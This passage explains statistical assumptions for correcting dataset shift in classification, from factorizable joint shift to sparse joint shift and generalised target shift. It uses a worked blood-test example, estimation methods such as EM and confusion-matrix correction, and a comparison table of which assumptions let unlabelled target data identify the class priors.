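Instead of an importance weight that depends only on the features or only on the label, *Domain Adaptation with Factorizable Joint Shift* (2022), by He, Yang and Wang, allows a product of one factor of each kind:

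$$w(x,y)=u(x)\,v(y).$$

This is factorizable joint shift. Setting v to 1 for every label gives covariate shift, and setting u to 1 for every feature value gives prior probability shift.

It isn't obvious from this formula that anything stays fixed. But if we compare two classes at the same x, the factor u(x) cancels:

$$\frac{q(1\mid x)}{q(0\mid x)}=\frac{v(1)}{v(0)}\cdot\frac{p(1\mid x)}{p(0\mid x)}.$$

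The posterior odds therefore change by the same factor at every x. Under covariate shift the factor is 1, and under prior probability shift it is the ratio of the new prior odds to the old ones. Factorizable joint shift allows any positive factor.

Every factorizable joint shift is a prior probability shift followed by a covariate shift, as Dong, Jiang and Yang observed in 2025. Tasche extended the result to labels of any kind in 2026. Weighting the source by v(y) alone, rescaled to average 1, produces a prior probability shift. Then weighting the result by u(x), again rescaled, produces a covariate shift. Together the two steps apply the weight w(x, y). The order of multiplication doesn't matter, so the covariate shift can also come first.

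In the blood test example, suppose illness doubles from 20% to 40%, so that 48% of people score high. A clinic then keeps a larger share of high scorers' files than of low scorers' files, until high scorers make up 55% of its records. The first step raises the probability that a high scorer is ill from 0.529 to 0.75, and the second does not change it. In the clinic's records, 44.7% of people are ill. A covariate shift followed by a prior probability shift could produce the same records. The covariate shift would raise the share of high scores from 34% to 40.6% and the share of ill people from 20% to 23.3%, and the prior probability shift would then raise the share of ill people to 44.7%.

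### Any class prior fits

The second region also has 55% high scores, so this gives a third answer for its illness rate, after 30.5% under covariate shift and 50% under prior probability shift. There are infinitely many more. Choose any factor for the posterior odds, apply it to the source posteriors, and combine the results with the observed scores:

| Factor on the odds | P(ill given high) | P(ill given low) | Share ill |
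|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.101 | 0.003 | 5.7% |
| 1 (covariate shift) | 0.529 | 0.030 | 30.5% |
| 2.67 | 0.750 | 0.077 | 44.7% |
| 4 (prior probability shift) | 0.818 | 0.111 | 50.0% |
| 100 | 0.991 | 0.758 | 88.6% |

Every row has 55% high scores and satisfies factorizable joint shift. As the factor goes from 0 to infinity, the share of ill people rises continuously from 0 to 1. Tasche proved this in *Factorizable Joint Shift in Multinomial Classification* (2022) for any two-class problem in which no feature value determines the class. If the features carry some information about the class, each class prior corresponds to exactly one factor.

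The condition about certainty matters because if 10% of people in the target had a score that only ill people get, the illness rate there could not be below 10%.

The same construction works for k > 2 classes, with k − 1 free factors, one for each class except the last. The unlabelled data supply no equation for any of them. He, Yang and Wang acknowledged in *Domain Adaptation with Factorizable Joint Shift* that there is too little information to find the two factors without target labels. Their method for unlabelled targets tended to return plain covariate shift. Tasche traces this to a step that averages v over the source posteriors, which implicitly assumes that those posteriors still hold in the target.

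Outside information about the class priors would solve the problem. *Factorizable Joint Shift in Multinomial Classification* suggests central banks and national statistics offices as sources. If a health survey put illness in the second region at 40%, the factor would be 1.90, and 68.1% of high scorers would be ill. In general, one can find the weights by alternately rescaling the table's columns to match the known feature shares and its rows to match the known class priors. This procedure, called iterative proportional fitting, always converges for a table with no empty cells.

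Factorizable joint shift still excludes some changes. With two classes, if P(X) and P(Y) both stay the same under factorizable joint shift, the joint distribution must stay the same too, so it can't describe a concept shift that leaves both marginals unchanged.

### The same change in every class

We can get back to a unique answer by restricting u. Lang and Liu (2025), in *Unsupervised optimal deep transfer learning for classification under general conditional shift*, assume that the class-conditional distributions may change, but by the same factor in every class:

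$$\frac{q(x\mid y)}{p(x\mid y)}=h(x)\quad\text{for every }y.$$

Under this assumption, the importance weight is h(x)q(y)/p(y), so the shift is a factorizable joint shift whose label factor must equal the ratio of class priors. Prior probability shift is the case where h is 1 everywhere. Tasche had proposed the two-class version of the assumption in 2017 under the name "invariant density ratio".

The function h has less freedom than it seems to. Since the new class-conditional probabilities must add up to 1 in each class,

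$$\sum_x h(x)\,p(x\mid y)=1\quad\text{for every }y.$$

For the two-valued blood test, this means 0.9h(high) + 0.1h(low) = 1 and 0.2h(high) + 0.8h(low) = 1. The only solution is h(high) = h(low) = 1, so general conditional shift reduces to prior probability shift in this example.

For the three-level score, prior probability shift could not produce the target with 45% low, 25% raised and 30% very high scores. General conditional shift fits this target exactly if 53.2% of people are ill and h is 1.05 for low scores, 0.76 for raised scores and 1.22 for very high scores.

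Lang and Liu prove that the solution is unique if the class-conditional distributions are linearly independent, the same condition as for prior probability shift. For any candidate priors, h(x) is the observed q(x) divided by the mixture those priors would produce. Requiring the probabilities in each class to add up to 1 then gives k equations for the priors. The EM algorithm solves these equations when it has a solution with no class at zero, so it gives the right class priors under this wider assumption too. The confusion matrix method doesn't, and gives 50% instead of 53.2% if it counts raised and very high scores together as "ill".

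The factor h also cancels from the target posteriors, so the usual correction for new class priors still applies without an estimate of h. Lang and Liu estimate the source posteriors with a neural network and the new priors by maximum likelihood. They prove that the error in the estimated priors shrinks like $1/\sqrt{n}$ with n target cases, apart from a term that comes from the error in the source posteriors.

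The extra freedom makes the assumption harder to test. With m feature values, h adds m − k unknowns to the k − 1 class priors, for a total of m − 1. The unlabelled data also supply m − 1 equations, so none are left over to check the assumption. The data can refute it only when the equations have no valid solution.

It also isn't clear how often a real change would have this form. In Lang and Liu's example, patients with a given disease may have different symptoms since COVID-19. For the assumption to hold, each pattern of symptoms would have to become more or less common by the same factor in every disease. If a cough is the only recorded symptom and two diseases produce it at different rates, those rates can't change under the assumption.

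Generalised label shift, from *Domain Adaptation with Conditional Distribution Matching and Generalized Label Shift*, assumes that prior probability shift holds for some representation R of the features, even if it fails for the features themselves. A constant representation always meets this condition but is useless, so R must also keep the information about the label. Tasche proves that if R is sufficient in both the source and the target, the original features satisfy general conditional shift, which is factorizable joint shift with the label factor equal to the ratio of class priors. Someone who believes that a suitable representation exists can therefore skip the search for it and apply the EM algorithm to the source posteriors.

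### Prior probability shift within groups

Medical tests often work differently at different ages. If the target population is older, the test's overall sensitivity changes, even if its sensitivity within each age group doesn't. Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou proposed sparse joint shift in 2022 for situations like this. In Tasche's slightly more general form, T(X) is some summary of the features, such as age group, and

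$$Q(X\in M\mid Y=y,\,T(X)=t)=P(X\in M\mid Y=y,\,T(X)=t)$$

for every set M of feature values, every class y and every value t. The joint distribution of the label and the summary can change freely, but the remaining features must have the same distribution among people of the same class and age group.

If T(X) is constant, everyone is in one group and the definition becomes prior probability shift. Tasche's *Sparse joint shift in multinomial classification* (2023) shows that prior probability shift also implies sparse joint shift for any other choice of features. A finer summary gives a weaker assumption. If T(X) is X itself, the assumption holds nothing fixed and every shift satisfies it, so the summary has to be sparse.

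Covariate shift is not in general a special case of sparse joint shift. If a hospital discards half of its low scorers' files, P(ill | age, score) stays the same, but a larger share of the ill people in each age group now have high scores. Sparse joint shift with age as the summary then fails. Under a mild condition, the two assumptions coincide when the distribution of the other features within each age group, taking ill and healthy people together, stays the same. Tasche points out that one can check whether this distribution has changed without target labels, because it involves only the features.

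The estimation procedure applies the confusion matrix method to each group separately. It trains one classifier on all the source data, splits both samples by T, and measures the classifier's error rates within each source group. It then solves the equations for the class shares in each target group and averages the results, weighted by group size.

Suppose that half of the people in the source are over 60 and that 20% of each age group is ill. The test's sensitivity is 85% in younger people and 95% in older people, which averages to 90%, as before. Its false positive rate is 10% in younger people and 30% in older people, which averages to 20%. In the second region, 80% of people are over 60.

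| Age group | Sensitivity | False positive rate | High scores in target | Estimated share ill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 or under | 85% | 10% | 25% | 20% |
| Over 60 | 95% | 30% | 62.5% | 50% |

The overall illness rate is 0.2 × 20% + 0.8 × 50% = 44%. The share of high scores is still 55%, so the method without age groups would give 50%, because it would count some of the older people's false positives as illness.

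Stratifying reduces precision only slightly here. With 1,000 people tested, the overall estimate has a standard error of 2.3 percentage points, compared with 2.2 for the unstratified method, though the standard error for the younger group is about 4.1. These figures don't include errors in the measured sensitivities, which would matter more if some groups had few ill people in the source.

Tasche suggests using the stratified method to check the assumption of prior probability shift. If the assumption is true, stratifying by any summary should give the same answer apart from chance, so a difference between 44% and 50% that is too large to be chance would count against it. This example also allows a simpler check. Half of the source's ill people and half of its healthy people are over 60, so a change in the illness rate alone could not produce a population in which 80% are over 60.

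If we know the right summary, the answer is unique as long as the other features distinguish the classes within every group, meaning that their distributions for the different classes are linearly independent. A test that worked only in older people would leave the younger group's illness rate unknown. If we have to choose between two summaries, such as age and sex, the features must distinguish the classes within every combination of the two. Any two solutions that match the same unlabelled data then agree on the whole target distribution. Tasche expects a reasonably accurate classifier to meet this condition most of the time.

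Finding the summary is harder. Chen, Zaharia and Zou suggested two ways to search for it by brute force, but Tasche doubts that they are reliable and calls the choice an open research problem.

### Class shares that vary with age

The overall class prior can stay the same under this kind of shift. *A generalized approach to label shift* (Teisseyre and Mielniczuk, 2025) gives the example of a disease that affects 20% of people up to the age of 40 and 40% of older people in the source population. In the target population, the rates are 10% and 50%. If the two age groups are equally large, the overall rate is 30% in both populations. A correction based only on the overall class prior would then leave the predictions unchanged, even though the risk has fallen for younger people and risen for older people.

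Their conditional probability shift, like sparse joint shift, keeps P(X | Y, Z) fixed, where Z is the feature on which the class shares depend and X now stands for the remaining features. They exclude only the case where P(Z) changes and P(Y | Z) doesn't, since that is a covariate shift.

Instead of solving for each group separately, they assume that Q(Y | Z) follows a multinomial logistic regression, so Z can be continuous or include several features. An EM algorithm fits this regression. Each round first corrects the source posteriors,

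$$q(y\mid x,z)\;\propto\;\frac{q(y\mid z)}{p(y\mid z)}\;p(y\mid x,z),$$

and then refits the regression to the corrected probabilities. The likelihood never falls from one round to the next. The regression supplies extra information by linking the groups, which helps when some ages have few patients but misleads if the true relationship has another shape.

Teisseyre and Mielniczuk tested the method on records of 33,166 intensive care patients. They resampled the data so that a disease was equally common in both age groups in the source but more common among patients over 60 in the target. The table gives results for chronic obstructive pulmonary disease with a logistic regression classifier. Balanced accuracy is the average of the shares of ill and healthy patients that a method classifies correctly, so guessing scores 0.5. SEES is the method of Chen, Zaharia and Zou.

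| Rate in source | Target rate over 60 | No correction | Confusion matrix | EM for prior probability shift | SEES | Conditional probability shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 35% | 0.510 | 0.578 | 0.567 | 0.517 | 0.608 |
| 5% | 75% | 0.508 | 0.612 | 0.626 | 0.608 | 0.796 |
| 10% | 80% | 0.524 | 0.623 | 0.635 | 0.774 | 0.842 |
| 20% | 90% | 0.582 | 0.634 | 0.641 | 0.855 | 0.845 |

The methods for prior probability shift gained much less because they apply the same correction to both age groups. But the resampling made the new assumption true, and much of the benefit comes from detecting that age has become a strong predictor. If the two age groups are the same size, predicting illness for everyone over 60 and no one else would score about 0.86 in the second row, though nobody could know that without target labels or an assumption like this one.

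### Classes that move and stretch

Kun Zhang, Bernhard Schölkopf and colleagues introduced generalised target shift in *Domain Adaptation under Target and Conditional Shift* (2013). It allows both P(Y) and P(X | Y) to change. To make the problem solvable, they assume that each class-conditional distribution changes only in location and scale, while its general shape stays fixed. For example, a new machine might add 5 to ill people's readings and double the spread of healthy people's.

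The two classes' distributions must differ enough in shape to be told apart after they are moved and stretched. Suppose each class follows a bell curve, and the target contains one bell curve with 30% of the cases and another with 70%. Moving and stretching can turn either source curve into either target curve, so the share of ill people could be 30% or 70%. The share is unique if the class distributions remain linearly independent under any changes in location and scale, in the stronger sense that Zhang, Schölkopf and colleagues define.

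### The assumptions compared

For m feature values and k classes, the table gives the number of unknowns that remain once we know the source distribution and the target's feature distribution. N is the number of groups into which T divides the cases. For the answers in the last column, we assume that the support condition holds.

| Assumption | What stays fixed | Unknowns | Do unlabelled target data suffice? |
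|---|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing | m(k − 1) probabilities | No |
| Covariate shift | P(Y given X) | None | Yes |
| Prior probability shift | P(X given Y) | k − 1 class priors | Yes, if the classes are linearly independent |
| Factorizable joint shift | Posterior odds, up to one factor for each pair of classes | k − 1 factors | No, but knowing the class priors is enough |
| General conditional shift | Ratios of the classes' feature distributions | k − 1 class priors, which then determine h | Yes, if the classes are linearly independent |
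| Generalised label shift | P(R given Y) for a representation R | k − 1 class priors, and R if unknown | Yes, if R is known and the classes are linearly independent in it; predicting labels from R without loss also requires sufficiency |
| Sparse joint shift | P(X given Y and T(X)) | N(k − 1) class shares, and T if unknown | Yes, if T is known and the classes are linearly independent in every group; an unknown T needs a stronger condition |
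| Conditional probability shift | P(X given Y and Z) | Parameters of the model for Q(Y given Z) | Yes, if Z is known, the model is right and the other features distinguish the classes |
| Generalised target shift | Shape of P(X given Y), apart from location and scale | k − 1 class priors, and a location and scale change for each class | Yes, if no change of location and scale can make the classes linearly dependent |
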